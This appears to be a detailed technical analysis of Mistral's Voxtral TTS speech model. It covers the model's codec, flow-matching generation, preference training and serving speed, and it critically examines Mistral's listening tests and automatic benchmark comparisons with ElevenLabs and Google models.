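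Mistral also trains eight discriminators, networks that learn to tell original audio from rebuilt audio. Each works on spectrograms computed with a different window length, from 2,296 samples (96 milliseconds) down to 76 samples (3 milliseconds). Long windows separate close frequencies, which helps detect pitch errors. Short windows show exactly when a sound starts. The discriminators improve as the codec does, so the codec can't rely on a fixed weakness in them.

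Mistral runs the original and the rebuilt audio through each discriminator and trains the codec so that the discriminator's internal values match for both, layer by layer. This gives the codec much more detailed feedback than the usual adversarial training, which rewards it when the discriminators classify the rebuilt audio as real rather than fake.

The Moshi team had already trained Mimi once with both kinds of loss and once with only the adversarial kind. They asked 20 listeners to rate how close each version's output was to the original recordings. The version trained with both losses scored 58.8 out of 100, and the adversarial-only version scored 81.0. On VisQOL, an automatic measure of audio quality, the version trained with both losses scored higher, at 2.82 compared with 1.84.

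Mistral relies on the simpler reconstruction losses most at the start of training, when the discriminators haven't yet learned to give the codec useful feedback. Following Parker and colleagues, it multiplies both reconstruction losses by 0.9999^*t*, where *t* is the number of training steps so far. This weight falls to a half after about 6,900 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000. The discriminator loss and the Whisper loss keep a weight of 1 throughout. A further loss term, with a weight of 0.1, keeps the encoder's semantic vectors close to the codebook entries that replace them.

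### The comparison with Mimi

Mistral compared the codec with Mimi on Expresso, a collection of expressive speech. Both codecs produce 12.5 frames per second, but Mimi builds its acoustic tokens in layers. The first token approximates the sound, and each later token encodes the remaining error. Users can therefore drop the later tokens to save space, and Mistral tested Mimi with 8, 16 and 32 tokens per frame.

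| Measure | Mimi, 8 tokens | Mimi, 16 tokens | Voxtral Codec, 37 tokens | Mimi, 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate (kbps) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Mel-spectrogram distance (lower is better) | 0.702 | 0.618 | 0.545 | 0.552 |
| Spectrogram distance (lower is better) | 1.177 | 1.100 | 0.982 | 1.040 |
| PESQ, estimated quality | 2.07 | 2.67 | 3.05 | 3.18 |
| ESTOI, estimated intelligibility | 0.803 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.910 |
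| Words transcribed differently (lower is better) | 11.75% | 11.01% | 10.66% | 10.25% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.672 | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.902 |

At a similar bitrate, Voxtral Codec beats Mimi on all six measures. When Mimi uses twice the bitrate, it leads on all of them except the two spectrogram distances, where Voxtral Codec is still ahead.

Voxtral Codec has a small lead over Mimi in speaker similarity, the measure that matters most for cloning. It scores 0.014 higher than Mimi at 16 tokens, while Mimi's score rises by 0.073 when it goes from 16 tokens to 32. A higher bitrate would probably have preserved voices better, but the model would have had to generate more tokens.

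More than one word in ten comes out differently when software transcribes the rebuilt audio instead of the original. Quadrupling Mimi's bitrate lowers this figure only from 11.75% to 10.25%, so most of the differences probably come from the transcription software, which may make mistakes on expressive speech whatever the codec does.

It is less clear how well the table reflects the actual sound. The Moshi team warned that automatic measures can go badly wrong when two codecs have different training losses. Mimi trained without reconstruction losses, while Voxtral Codec began training with one that penalises spectrogram differences, so the two spectrogram distances may make it look better than it sounds. Mistral held an internal listening test and judged its codec "comparable or better" than Mimi at 16 tokens on speech, but it published no scores. It also gives no results for a version of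 the codec without the Whisper loss, so there is no way to tell how much of the lead, if any, comes from the recogniser.

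## How the model produces speech and how it was trained

The codec only translates between sound and tokens. Voxtral TTS uses two more networks to turn text into tokens. The backbone, a transformer with 3.4 billion parameters, picks the semantic token for each frame. A flow-matching network with 390 million parameters then generates the frame's 36 acoustic tokens.

The backbone started as Ministral 3B, a language model that Mistral had already used in Voxtral Realtime. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral made that model by shrinking the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. It removed the layers and dimensions that seemed to matter least and trained what was left to reproduce the larger model's predictions. Doing this three times produced models with 14, 8 and finally 3 billion parameters. The smallest has 26 layers and represents each position in its input with 3,072 numbers.

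The 3B model lost some of the original's ability. On a knowledge test in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, it averaged 68.4%, compared with 78.8% for the original. This loss probably matters little for speech, since the backbone only has to work out how a sentence should sound.

### One frame, step by step

Say a user supplies ten seconds of reference audio and a sentence to speak.

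1. The codec's encoder turns the recording into 125 frames of 37 tokens each. Every token has an entry of 3,072 numbers in a lookup table, and the software adds up the 37 entries of each frame. A frame therefore takes up one position in the backbone's input, and the whole recording takes up 125 positions instead of 4,625. (In Mistral's public download, which has no encoder, a preset voice replaces the recording.)
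2. The text tokens follow the recording. The backbone processes the whole sequence and produces a hidden state *h* of 3,072 numbers for the next frame.
3. A linear layer converts *h* into a score for each of the 8,192 semantic tokens, plus one for a marker that ends the audio. The software takes the token with the highest score.
4. The flow-matching network starts from 36 random numbers and, guided by *h*, moves them towards realistic acoustic values.
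5. The software rounds each value to one of 21 levels, which gives the 36 acoustic tokens. It adds up the lookup entries of the new frame and appends the result to the backbone's input.
6. The backbone continues with the next frame, until the end marker gets the highest score.

The flow-matching network receives *h* but not the semantic token, according to the model's code in vLLM, an open-source project for running AI models on servers. This works because the model picks the semantic token with the highest score, which *h* fully determines. If Voxtral TTS picked the token partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the acoustic values might fit a different semantic token from the one picked.

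SGLang-Omni, an alternative to vLLM's software, also always picks the highest-scoring option. Its documentation page, also titled *Voxtral TTS*, describes generation as deterministic. Step 3 is deterministic, but vLLM's code draws new random numbers for every frame in step 4, so the same request can produce slightly different audio.

### From noise to 36 numbers

The flow-matching network is a transformer with only three layers. Its input has three positions, which hold the current 36 values, the time *t* (from 0 to 1), and the hidden state *h*. It outputs a velocity for each value, meaning how fast and in which direction the value should move.

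To train it, Mistral needs examples of correct velocities. Write *x*₀ for the noise and *x*₁ for the real acoustic values of a frame. The training software picks a random *t* and mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

The correct velocity is *x*₁ − *x*₀, the straight line from the noise to the real values. If one of the 36 numbers has noise of −0.4 and a real value of 0.6, then at *t* = 0.25 the mixture is −0.15 and the correct velocity is 1. The loss is the squared difference between the network's velocity and the correct one. (*Voxtral TTS* uses *x*₀ for noise when it describes generation, as vLLM's code does, but swaps the two symbols when it describes training.)

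Training a network to predict the 36 values directly would be simpler, but the speech would sound blurred. Pavan Kumar Reddy, who leads audio research at Mistral, explained why on a podcast, Latent Space's *Mistral*. The same speaker can say the same word in several ways, and the network would predict their average. Suppose one value is 0.8 when the pitch rises and −0.8 when it falls, and both are equally common. A network trained to predict a single number with the smallest squared error will predict 0, which matches neither.

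Flow matching mostly avoids this. At the start, the values are pure noise and the velocity points towards an average of all the plausible readings. After a step or two, the values are closer to some readings than to others, and the later velocities lead towards one of those, which can vary with the starting noise.

### Guidance, and one step in numbers

At each step, the network runs twice, once with *h* and once with zeros in its place. The second run gives the velocity for speech in general, without any particular text or voice. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

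*v* = *α* · *v*(with *h*) + (1 − *α*) · *v*(without *h*)

new *x* = *x* + *v* · Δ*t*

Mistral uses *α* = 1.2 and eight steps, so Δ*t* = 1/8. Suppose one of the 36 values is currently −0.30, the velocity with *h* is 0.90 and the velocity without it is 0.40. Then

*v* = 1.2 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 1.00

new *x* = −0.30 + 1.00 / 8 = −0.175

Without guidance, *v* would have been 0.90, so guidance has pushed the value a little further in the direction indicated by *h*. The network then computes new velocities at the new position, and the process repeats until *t* reaches 1. If the value ends at 0.68, the software rounds it to 0.7. It sets values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1.

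The network can work without *h* because Mistral hid *h* from it in 10% of cases during training.

A higher *α* improved all of Mistral's automatic scores, including similarity to the speaker, except UTMOS-v2, which predicts how natural listeners would find a recording. In Mistral's internal listening tests, however, a high *α* made the output follow the reference audio too closely and lose emotions implied by the text. For example, a voice cloned from a calm recording would stay calm even when reading good news.

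*Voxtral TTS* doesn't explain this. Possibly, a frame of a particular person's speech differs from average speech mostly in voice and only slightly in mood, so exaggerating the difference strengthens the voice much more than the mood. Mistral chose a value of 1.2, which worked best with professional recordings, and suggests that a higher value may work better for noisier everyday recordings.

### Eight steps, sixteen passes

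Ten seconds of speech has 125 frames. The backbone runs once for each, or 125 times. The flow-matching network takes eight steps per frame and runs twice in each step, so it runs 125 × 8 × 2 = 2,000 times. (vLLM's code computes the two runs of a step together, which leaves 1,000 rounds to wait for.)

The flow-matching network is smaller than the backbone but uses more compute per frame. Its sixteen passes through 390 million parameters total about 6.2 billion parameter uses, compared with 3.4 billion for the backbone's single pass, and each of the sixteen handles three positions rather than one. *Voxtral TTS* calls this network the bottleneck of generation. Guidance would take even more compute if Mistral also applied it to the backbone, which would then have to run twice per frame.

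The doubling probably also explains why Mistral's announcement gives 16 function evaluations per frame and the paper gives eight. Eight steps with two passes each make 16 passes, so the announcement's figure may be the number of passes and the paper's the number of steps. Neither document confirms this, and on the podcast Reddy mentioned running the network in 16 steps, so the announcement may describe a slower setting instead.

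Mistral chose eight steps after trying different numbers. Going from two to eight clearly improved the automatic scores, but beyond eight, similarity to the speaker rose only slightly and the number of wrong words went up a little. Fewer steps may be enough for some uses. *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*, the page for an outside developer's compressed version, reports that a speech recogniser perfectly transcribed a nine-word test sentence generated in only three steps, though this doesn't show that the voice still sounds like the right person.

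### Why not predict the acoustic tokens one by one?

Mistral also tried two more conventional designs. The first was a depth transformer, which Moshi uses. It is a small second language model that predicts each token in a frame from the ones before it. It can model different ways of saying a word because each choice narrows down the next, but it takes 36 steps to produce 36 acoustic tokens, while flow matching takes eight.

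The second was MaskGIT, a method from image generation that starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds. It has to process 38 positions in every round, including all 36 acoustic ones, whereas the flow-matching network processes three.

*Voxtral TTS* concludes that flow matching gives better quality, needs less computation and has a shorter delay. The step counts clearly show the shorter delay relative to the depth transformer, but the saving in computation is less obvious. A depth transformer can store its earlier results and so process each of its 36 positions once, while flow matching with guidance processes 16 × 3 = 48 positions. If the two networks were the same size, flow matching would need more arithmetic, though it would still finish sooner because much of the work happens in parallel.

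The only evidence on quality comes from Mistral. According to the paper, both alternatives worked reasonably well but did worse in listening tests, especially on expressivity, though it gives no scores. Reddy said on Latent Space that the depth transformer had worked "pretty well" but was slow.

Mistral didn't try the opposite extreme of generating a whole recording at once by flow matching. Reddy said this was because voice agents need to start speaking before the rest of the audio exists. Reddy also liked that speech became one more output of an ordinary language model, which should make it easier to build a single model for text and speech later. The method could be made faster, since image-generation researchers have got similar networks down to a single step.

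### Training on machine-made transcripts

Each training example consisted of a reference recording, the transcript of a target recording, and the target recording, separated by special markers. Mistral computed the loss only on the target recording. Because the examples didn't include a transcript of the reference recording, users don't need to transcribe their reference audio.

The loss has two parts. For the semantic token, it is the usual language-model loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. For the acoustic tokens, it is the squared error in velocity. Both parts train the backbone, because the flow-matching network depends on *h*.

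Mistral used its own speech recogniser, Voxtral Mini Transcribe, to write the transcripts. This is cheap and works for any recording, but the transcripts contain mistakes, and they reflect the habits of one program. *Voxtral TTS* describes several measures that deal with such problems:

- Mistral kept the backbone's lookup table for text fixed during training. Some words hardly ever appear in the transcripts, and their entries would otherwise have fallen out of step with the rest of the model.
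- A language model rewrote transcripts so that the model would learn to read both "5 - 4" and "five minus four".
- Frames without speech counted for less in the loss, and very long silences didn't count at all. Recordings are full of pauses, and silent frames are so alike that a model can easily learn to produce too many of them.

Mistral has said very little about the training recordings. The announcement mentions "a large speech dataset", but the paper doesn't say how many hours it contains, how they are split among the nine languages, where the recordings came from or whether the speakers consented. Mistral's download page names source datasets only for the preset voices. Microsoft's VALL-E paper, by comparison, named its training dataset and gave the number of hours and speakers. Without such information, no one outside Mistral can check whether a famous voice in a cloning test was new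 to the model, or whether the model does badly in a language because it had too little data.

### Learning from winners and losers

After this first stage, the model sometimes skipped words, made up others or gradually got quieter as it spoke. Mistral reduced these faults with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own outputs, one better than the other.

To make the pairs, Mistral took recordings of single speakers that it had kept out of the first stage. It gave each transcript and a randomly chosen persona to another of its models, Mistral Small Creative, which wrote a continuation or a reply. The speech model then read each new text several times in the voice of the recording. Software scored the results on wrong words, similarity to the speaker, steadiness of volume and predicted naturalness, and a language model also judged them. The paper mentions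 no human raters at this stage.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. For the semantic tokens, let *W* be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the winner compared with the copy, and *L* the same for the loser. The loss is

−log σ(*β* (*W* − *L*))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly the pairs count. At the start, *W* and *L* are both zero and the loss is 0.69. With *β* = 0.1, which Mistral uses here, *W* = 2 and *L* = −3 give σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The loss therefore falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser.

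The flow-matching network doesn't produce probabilities, so the acoustic tokens need a different measure. Mistral adapted one from *MR-FlowDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used it for generating music. The formula stays the same, but *W* is now how far the network's squared error on the winner has fallen below the frozen copy's, and *L* is the same for the loser. If the error on the winner falls from 10 to 9 and the error on the loser rises from 10 to 11, then *W* = 1 and *L* = −1. With Mistral's *β* of 0.5 for this part, the loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31.

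Voxtral TTS generates frame by frame, so Mistral draws a separate random *t* for each frame and adds up the errors. Ziv and colleagues' music model needs only one *t* per clip because it generates the whole clip at once. Mistral uses the same *t* and noise for the model and the frozen copy, since otherwise one might get a lower error by luck.

Mistral doesn't say how it combined the scores to choose a winner. Ziv and colleagues required the winner to beat the loser on all three of their scores, and on at least one by a margin that only 5% of pairs reached. Even with this strict rule, their results show a risk of training on automatic scores. For the larger of their two models, one of the three scores, predicted production quality, rose from 7.13 to 8.26 out of 10, but a standard measure of how far the output is from real music more than doubled, from 4.96 to 11.26.

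When Mistral trained the model for longer on the synthetic pairs, its speech became more robotic. Mistral therefore went through the pairs only once, with a very low learning rate, and mixed in ordinary training on high-quality recordings.

### What preference training changed

*Voxtral TTS* compares the model before and after DPO on two standard test sets, SEED-TTS and the multilingual MiniMax. Mistral transcribed the output with a speech recogniser and counted the words that differed from the text. It used UTMOS-v2 to predict naturalness, where a higher score is better.

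| Test | Words wrong before DPO | Words wrong after DPO | Naturalness before | Naturalness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% | 3.05 | 3.12 |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| Dutch | 3.10% | 1.99% | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| Italian | 2.18% | 1.32% | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| Portuguese | 1.17% | 1.02% | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| Arabic | 2.80% | 2.68% | 3.01 | 3.07 |
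| Spanish | 0.56% | 0.51% | 3.38 | 3.41 |
| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| SEED-TTS | 1.58% | 1.23% | 4.07 | 4.11 |

The average share of wrong words across the nine languages fell from 2.6% to 1.9%. More than half of the net improvement comes from German. The gains in naturalness are small in every language.

In Hindi, the share of wrong words rose by almost half, while predicted naturalness improved more than in any other language. Mistral gives no reason. The speech recogniser may make more mistakes in Hindi, which would have led Mistral's software to pick some of the worse recordings as "winners". Alternatively, the other scores may have outweighed the wrong words when the software made its picks.

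Mistral intended DPO to reduce wrong words and make the voice more similar to the speaker's, but the similarity score changed by no more than 0.01. The quality of the cloning therefore seems to come from the first stage of training and from the codec.

The word error rates need some caution, because wrong words were also one of the criteria for choosing winners, and because the test used Mistral's own recogniser, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2. A model can score better with one recogniser without becoming clearer to people, but this doesn't seem to have happened, at least in English. SGLang-Omni's page, *Voxtral TTS*, reports a test of the downloadable model on 1,088 English SEED-TTS sentences, with OpenAI's Whisper as the recogniser. In that test 1.20% of words were wrong, almost the same as Mistral's 1.23%, although the test used a preset voice instead of cloned ones. At least half of the sentences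 had no errors, while the worst had 43% of its words wrong.

### Streaming and speed on one H200

To send audio before the model finishes generating, Mistral runs the model in vLLM-Omni, vLLM's software for speech and other media. The software splits the work into two loops. The first generates tokens and collects them in a buffer. Whenever the buffer holds enough, the software passes a chunk of frames to the second loop, where the codec's decoder turns them into sound while the first loop continues. Each chunk repeats some frames from the previous one, because the sound might otherwise jump where two chunks meet.

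*Engineering TTS Inference in vLLM-Omni* (vLLM, 2026) explained that large chunks delay the first sound, but small ones give the decoder too little context for smooth audio. For Qwen3-TTS, an Alibaba model with a similar two-part design, vLLM's engineers made the first chunk smaller than the rest and gave the decoder earlier frames as context regardless of chunk size.

Mistral doesn't give the chunk size for Voxtral TTS, but the model's speed puts an upper limit on it. At an RTF of 0.103, the model computes an 80-millisecond frame in about 8 milliseconds. It can therefore generate at most eight frames, or about 0.6 seconds of speech, in the 70 milliseconds before the first sound, and probably generates fewer because it first has to process the text and the recording.

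Mistral ran its 500-character speed test on the H200 with up to 32 requests at once.

| Requests at once | Time to first audio | RTF | Characters per second, all requests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 ms | 0.103 | 119 |
| 16 | 331 ms | 0.237 | 879 |
| 32 | 552 ms | 0.302 | 1,431 |

With 32 requests at once, each takes about three times as long to compute as it would alone, but the processor produces 12 times as much speech in total because it can load the model's parameters from memory once and use them for all the requests. At a real-time factor (RTF) of 0.302, speech still arrives more than three times as fast as it plays, and in Mistral's test no listener would have heard a gap after the audio started.

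The time to first audio worsens most, growing almost eightfold to over half a second. If Voxtral Realtime transcribes the caller's words with its 480-millisecond delay, the caller waits about a second, plus the time the language model takes to write a reply.

*Voxtral TTS* concludes that one H200 can serve more than 30 users at once. For phone calls, this is probably an underestimate, because a request occupies the processor only while the model is generating speech. Each second of speech takes 0.302 seconds to generate, so if the agent speaks for half of a call, the call occupies the processor for 0.5 × 0.302 ≈ 15% of its length. Thus 32 simultaneous requests could correspond to about 200 calls if the replies were evenly spread, though in practice they wouldn't be.

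These figures also depend on the software. In the SGLang-Omni test, also on one H200 with 16 requests at once, the average RTF was 0.519, more than twice Mistral's 0.237. The software may not account for the whole gap, because the tests used different texts and fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time for short sentences. But software can make a large difference. When vLLM's engineers ran Qwen3-TTS with 64 requests, the processor generating the tokens was busy only about 14% of the time and otherwise mostly waited for instructions. After they removed much of this overhead, the same hardware produced 61.5% more speech.

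## Mistral's listening tests against ElevenLabs and Google

Mistral's evidence on how good Voxtral TTS sounds comes mainly from two listening tests that it ran itself. One used preset voices and the other cloned voices. In both, annotators compared Voxtral TTS with another system without knowing which was which. The main competitors were two ElevenLabs models, the fast Flash v2.5 and the slower, premium v3. The test with preset voices also included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS.

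### What a win rate measures

In each language, three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each pair of systems. For each pair of clips, they could rate one "slightly better" or "much better", or say that both were good or both bad. Mistral converted all clips to 24,000 samples per second so that differences in audio quality wouldn't sway the annotators.

Mistral reports the results as win rates, meaning the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred Voxtral TTS, excluding ties. For example, if annotators preferred Voxtral in 41 of 100 comparisons, preferred the opponent in 19 and called 40 a tie, the win rate would be 41 / (41 + 19) ≈ 68%, although Voxtral won only 41% of all comparisons. Mistral doesn't publish the number of ties.

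A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner was, since "slightly better" presumably counts as much as "much better". It doesn't show whether the winner was good either, because two poor systems can produce a 68% win rate as easily as two excellent ones.

### Preset voices

Mistral chose four of its own preset voices: a British woman, a British man, an American man and a French woman. It compared them with the competitors' voices of the same gender and accent. Of the 77 prompts, 66 called for a particular emotion and 11 were neutral.

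In one version of the test, the systems had to infer the emotion from the text, for example from "This is the best day of my life!" Voxtral TTS used a neutral recording as its reference audio. In the other version, Mistral requested the emotion, and did so differently for each system:

- Gemini received a written instruction, such as "Speak in an angry tone."
- ElevenLabs v3 received an emotion tag in brackets within the text.
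- Voxtral TTS accepts neither, so Mistral gave it a recording in which the same speaker expressed the emotion.

| Opponent | Voxtral's win rate, emotion inferred from text | Voxtral's win rate, emotion requested |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | – |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 35.4% |

Annotators preferred Google's Gemini to Voxtral TTS in almost two-thirds of comparisons, excluding ties. Mistral's paper calls Gemini the strongest model in the test, but the text of the announcement doesn't mention this result and describes Voxtral's performance as state-of-the-art.

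There may be an innocent reason for that. In an unfinished preview of the announcement, which Mistral put on a test site, it noted that Gemini's speech model could not yet stream, so users had to wait for the whole recording. That would rule it out for most phone calls, which are Mistral's main market. Audiobook producers don't need streaming, so on these results Gemini would have been the better choice for them.

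The version with requested emotions also somewhat favored Voxtral TTS. A tag only names an emotion, while a recording gives the model an example of how the speaker sounds when angry. Mistral can fairly reply that it used each system as a customer would have to, but a customer with only one calm recording of their spokesperson couldn't use the recording method.

Mistral claims "parity" with v3 on the strength of these results. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises caution with such claims, because a test that finds no difference between two systems may simply have been too small to find one. Mistral gives no margins of error, but the usual formula gives a rough idea:

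margin = 1.96 × √(*p* (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the win rate and *n* is the number of independent judgements. If the three annotators judged each of the 66 emotional prompts once, *n* is 198 and the margin is about 7 points, so the true win rate against v3 could be from 44% to 58%. If they judged all 66 prompts for each of the four voices, *n* is 792 and the range narrows to 47% to 55%. Both ranges are compatible with a small lead for either system.

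The same uncertainty affects the 55.4% result against v3. With 77 prompts and three annotators, the range is 49% to 62%, which includes a draw. With four times as many judgements, it narrows to 52% to 59% and no longer includes a draw. Gemini's lead is large enough to rule out a draw in both cases.

Six out of seven prompts called for an emotion, and Mistral doesn't give separate results for the neutral ones. The test therefore hardly measured the pleasant neutral voice that a support agent mostly needs when reading out an account balance.

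A later study suggests how much this could change the ranking. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), 654 listeners judged 120 short replies from customer-service calls, played at telephone sound quality. The study didn't include Voxtral TTS, but it did include Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, which had won Mistral's test of emotional speech. Gemini had a 33% chance of beating an average system when listeners chose which agent sounded more like a real person, and a 49% chance when they chose which agent they would rather talk to. A newer ElevenLabs model, v4 Turbo, scored 51% and 61%.

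### Cloned voices

For the cloning test, Mistral had Voxtral TTS and Flash v2.5 clone voices from high-quality recordings of two well-known speakers in each of the nine languages. Mistral's paper gives a figure of 77 prompts for each listening test. Annotators chose the better clip based on its likeness to the recording and how natural and expressive it sounded. According to the announcement, they also considered the accent.

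The ranges in the table are rough estimates calculated with the formula above, not figures from Mistral. They assume 231 independent judgements per language (77 prompts × 3 annotators).

| Language | Voxtral's win rate against Flash v2.5 | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 84–92% |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 75–85% |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 69–80% |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 67–79% |
| German | 72.0% | 66–78% |
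| English | 60.8% | 55–67% |
| Italian | 57.1% | 51–63% |
| French | 54.4% | 48–61% |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 43–56% |
| All nine | 68.4% | 66–70% |

Annotators clearly preferred Voxtral TTS overall, but their preference varied a lot by language. In Spanish they chose it seven times out of eight. In Dutch the two systems were level, in French Voxtral's lead was small enough to be chance, and in Italian the range of uncertainty only just excludes a tie.

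Voxtral TTS's win rate against Flash was about ten points higher with cloned voices (68.4%) than with preset voices (58.3%), and Mistral concludes in its paper that the model generalises far better to new voices. This doesn't follow, because the two tests covered different languages. The preset voices spoke only English and French. In the cloning test, the win rates for these two languages were 60.8% and 54.4%, an average of 57.6%, which is almost the same as with preset voices. The extra ten points come from the other seven languages. Voxtral TTS may just be better than Flash at Spanish, Hindi and Portuguese, whichever voice it uses. To find out, Mistral would have had to test preset voices in those languages too.

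The listening test also cannot show how much of the 68.4% is due to likeness. Depending on the annotator, a clone that sounds exactly like the speaker but a bit flat might beat or lose to a livelier one that sounds like someone else. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another speech model, avoided this problem by having twenty native speakers per language rate naturalness and similarity on separate scales.

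The recordings were also better than most customers would have. Mistral tuned the model's default guidance setting for professional audio, so the test shows Voxtral TTS under good conditions. It could do worse when cloning a voice from a voicemail, though Flash may too.

### Three annotators and two speakers

The ranges above are too narrow, for several reasons.

Ties reduce the number of judgements that count. If every judgement counts equally, the Dutch win rate of 49.4% requires at least 77 judgements. The actual number could be that low, which would make the margin of error 11 points instead of 6.

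A more serious problem is that the judgements aren't independent. If Flash happens to clone one of the two Spanish speakers badly, it will lose most of the comparisons with that speaker, and the 115 or so judgements will mostly repeat the same piece of information. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of judgements per speaker, and *ρ* measures how similar judgements of the same speaker are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Mistral doesn't publish the data needed to estimate *ρ*. But even if *ρ* were only 0.05, 231 judgements would be equivalent to 231 / (1 + 114 × 0.05) ≈ 34 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about 17 points. English and Italian would then be too close to call, like Dutch and French. The overall lead would remain, with a range of roughly 63% to 74%, because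 it draws on 18 speakers.

Girard and colleagues tested eight preset voices from each of six systems and found that voices within a system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did. They concluded that a test with only one voice per system can't separate the system's quality from the voice's. Mistral used two speakers per language for cloning and four preset voices, which is only slightly better than using one.

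Three annotators per language is also a small number. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) found that a Hindi test needed at least 20 listeners before its ranking of systems matched the full group's, and that in small tests adding listeners helped more than adding sentences. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar et al., 2026) found that a stable ranking of five to seven systems in ten Indian languages took 100 to 200 raters. Mistral compared only two systems at a time, which takes fewer people. A result as lopsided as the one in Hindi would probably hold up with more annotators, but a result like 57.1% might not.

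*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how consistently people rate spoken replies. Averaging over three or four raters gave moderate reliability, and good reliability required about nine. The raters judged what the replies said rather than how the voice sounded, so these numbers may not apply exactly to tests of voice quality. Raters also tended to favour whichever reply they heard second. Girard and colleagues controlled for this by playing every pair in both orders to different listeners, but Mistral's paper doesn't mention playback order.

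### The higher figures at launch

On the day of the release, VentureBeat reported higher win rates against Flash v2.5: 62.8% instead of 58.3% for preset voices, and 69.9% instead of 68.4% for cloned voices. The article attributes both higher figures to Mistral.

Different ways of averaging don't explain the gap. The 68.4% counts every judgement equally, and a simple average of the nine languages gives 67.6%, which is further from 69.9%. Counting each tie as half a win would also lower the figures towards 50%.

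VentureBeat most likely had results from an earlier round of testing. Its speed figures differ from Mistral's final ones but also appear in the unfinished preview, so at least part of the article seems to come from earlier material. The preview's text has no win rates, though, so this is a guess. If Mistral did repeat the test, with 231 judgements each time, the two results would differ by 4.5 points or more about a third of the time by chance. The paper's figures are better to use because the paper explains how Mistral got them.

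### Opponents that Mistral left out

Mistral published no listening test of cloned voices against ElevenLabs v3 or Gemini. The widely quoted 68.4% is Voxtral's win rate against ElevenLabs' fast, cheap model, so it doesn't measure how a Voxtral clone compares with the best clone ElevenLabs could make at the time. The only comparison with v3 on cloning was scored by software.

Mistral also didn't compare Voxtral with any model from OpenAI or Deepgram, though both compete for the same customers. Voxtral probably wouldn't have lost to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS, which came last of six systems on both questions in Girard and colleagues' study. It also came sixth of seven in Anand and colleagues' study, where ElevenLabs v3 shared second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, another Google model. Deepgram's Aura-2 did better in the customer-service study, with a 55% chance of beating an average system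 on sounding human, but only a 40% chance on being the agent people would rather talk to.

The listening tests also didn't include downloadable voice-cloning models, such as Chatterbox and CosyVoice. These are the real alternatives to Voxtral TTS for someone who wants to run a model on their own computer.

Finally, neither test included recordings of real people reading the same prompts. The announcement says that Voxtral TTS "passes the human test", but beating another TTS system doesn't show this. When Girard and colleagues compared six systems with human actors, listeners judged the system more human-sounding only 19% of the time.

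### The automatic scores

Mistral also used software to score Voxtral TTS and both ElevenLabs models on SEED-TTS and MiniMax, again counting wrong words with its own speech recogniser. The languages below follow the order of the cloning table.

| Words wrong (lower is better) | Voxtral TTS | ElevenLabs v3 | ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.51% | 0.87% | 0.49% |
| Hindi | 4.99% | 8.71% | 5.08% |
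| Portuguese | 1.02% | 0.92% | 1.15% |
| Arabic | 2.68% | 3.67% | 2.86% |
| German | 0.83% | 0.45% | 1.08% |
| English | 0.63% | 0.48% | 0.33% |
| Italian | 1.32% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| French | 3.22% | 2.34% | 2.26% |
| Dutch | 1.99% | 1.52% | 0.83% |
| SEED-TTS | 1.23% | 1.26% | 0.86% |

No system is best in every language. Across the nine languages, Flash gets an average of 1.6% of words wrong, Voxtral TTS 1.9% and v3 2.2%. Without its poor result in Hindi, v3 would have a lower average than Voxtral TTS.

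Many of these gaps are tiny. According to *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), which introduced the multilingual test set, the set has 100 sentences per language, and two speakers each provide the voice for 50 of them. If sentences average 15 words, Voxtral TTS and Flash differ in English by four or five words out of 1,500.

The recogniser may bias the results, because an earlier version of it wrote transcripts that Voxtral TTS learned from. SGLang-Omni's Whisper test suggests that the effect is small in English, but that test didn't include ElevenLabs. Any bias most likely favours Mistral, which makes Flash's lower average more convincing.

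Voxtral TTS does better on the other two scores, predicted naturalness (UTMOS-v2) and speaker similarity. To measure speaker similarity, a speaker-recognition network converts the cloned speech and the reference audio into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two.

| Test | Naturalness: Voxtral TTS | v3 | Flash v2.5 | Similarity: Voxtral TTS | v3 | Flash v2.5 |
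|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.41 | 3.18 | 2.99 | 0.762 | 0.443 | 0.541 |
| Hindi | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 0.839 | 0.707 | 0.679 |
| Portuguese | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.642 |
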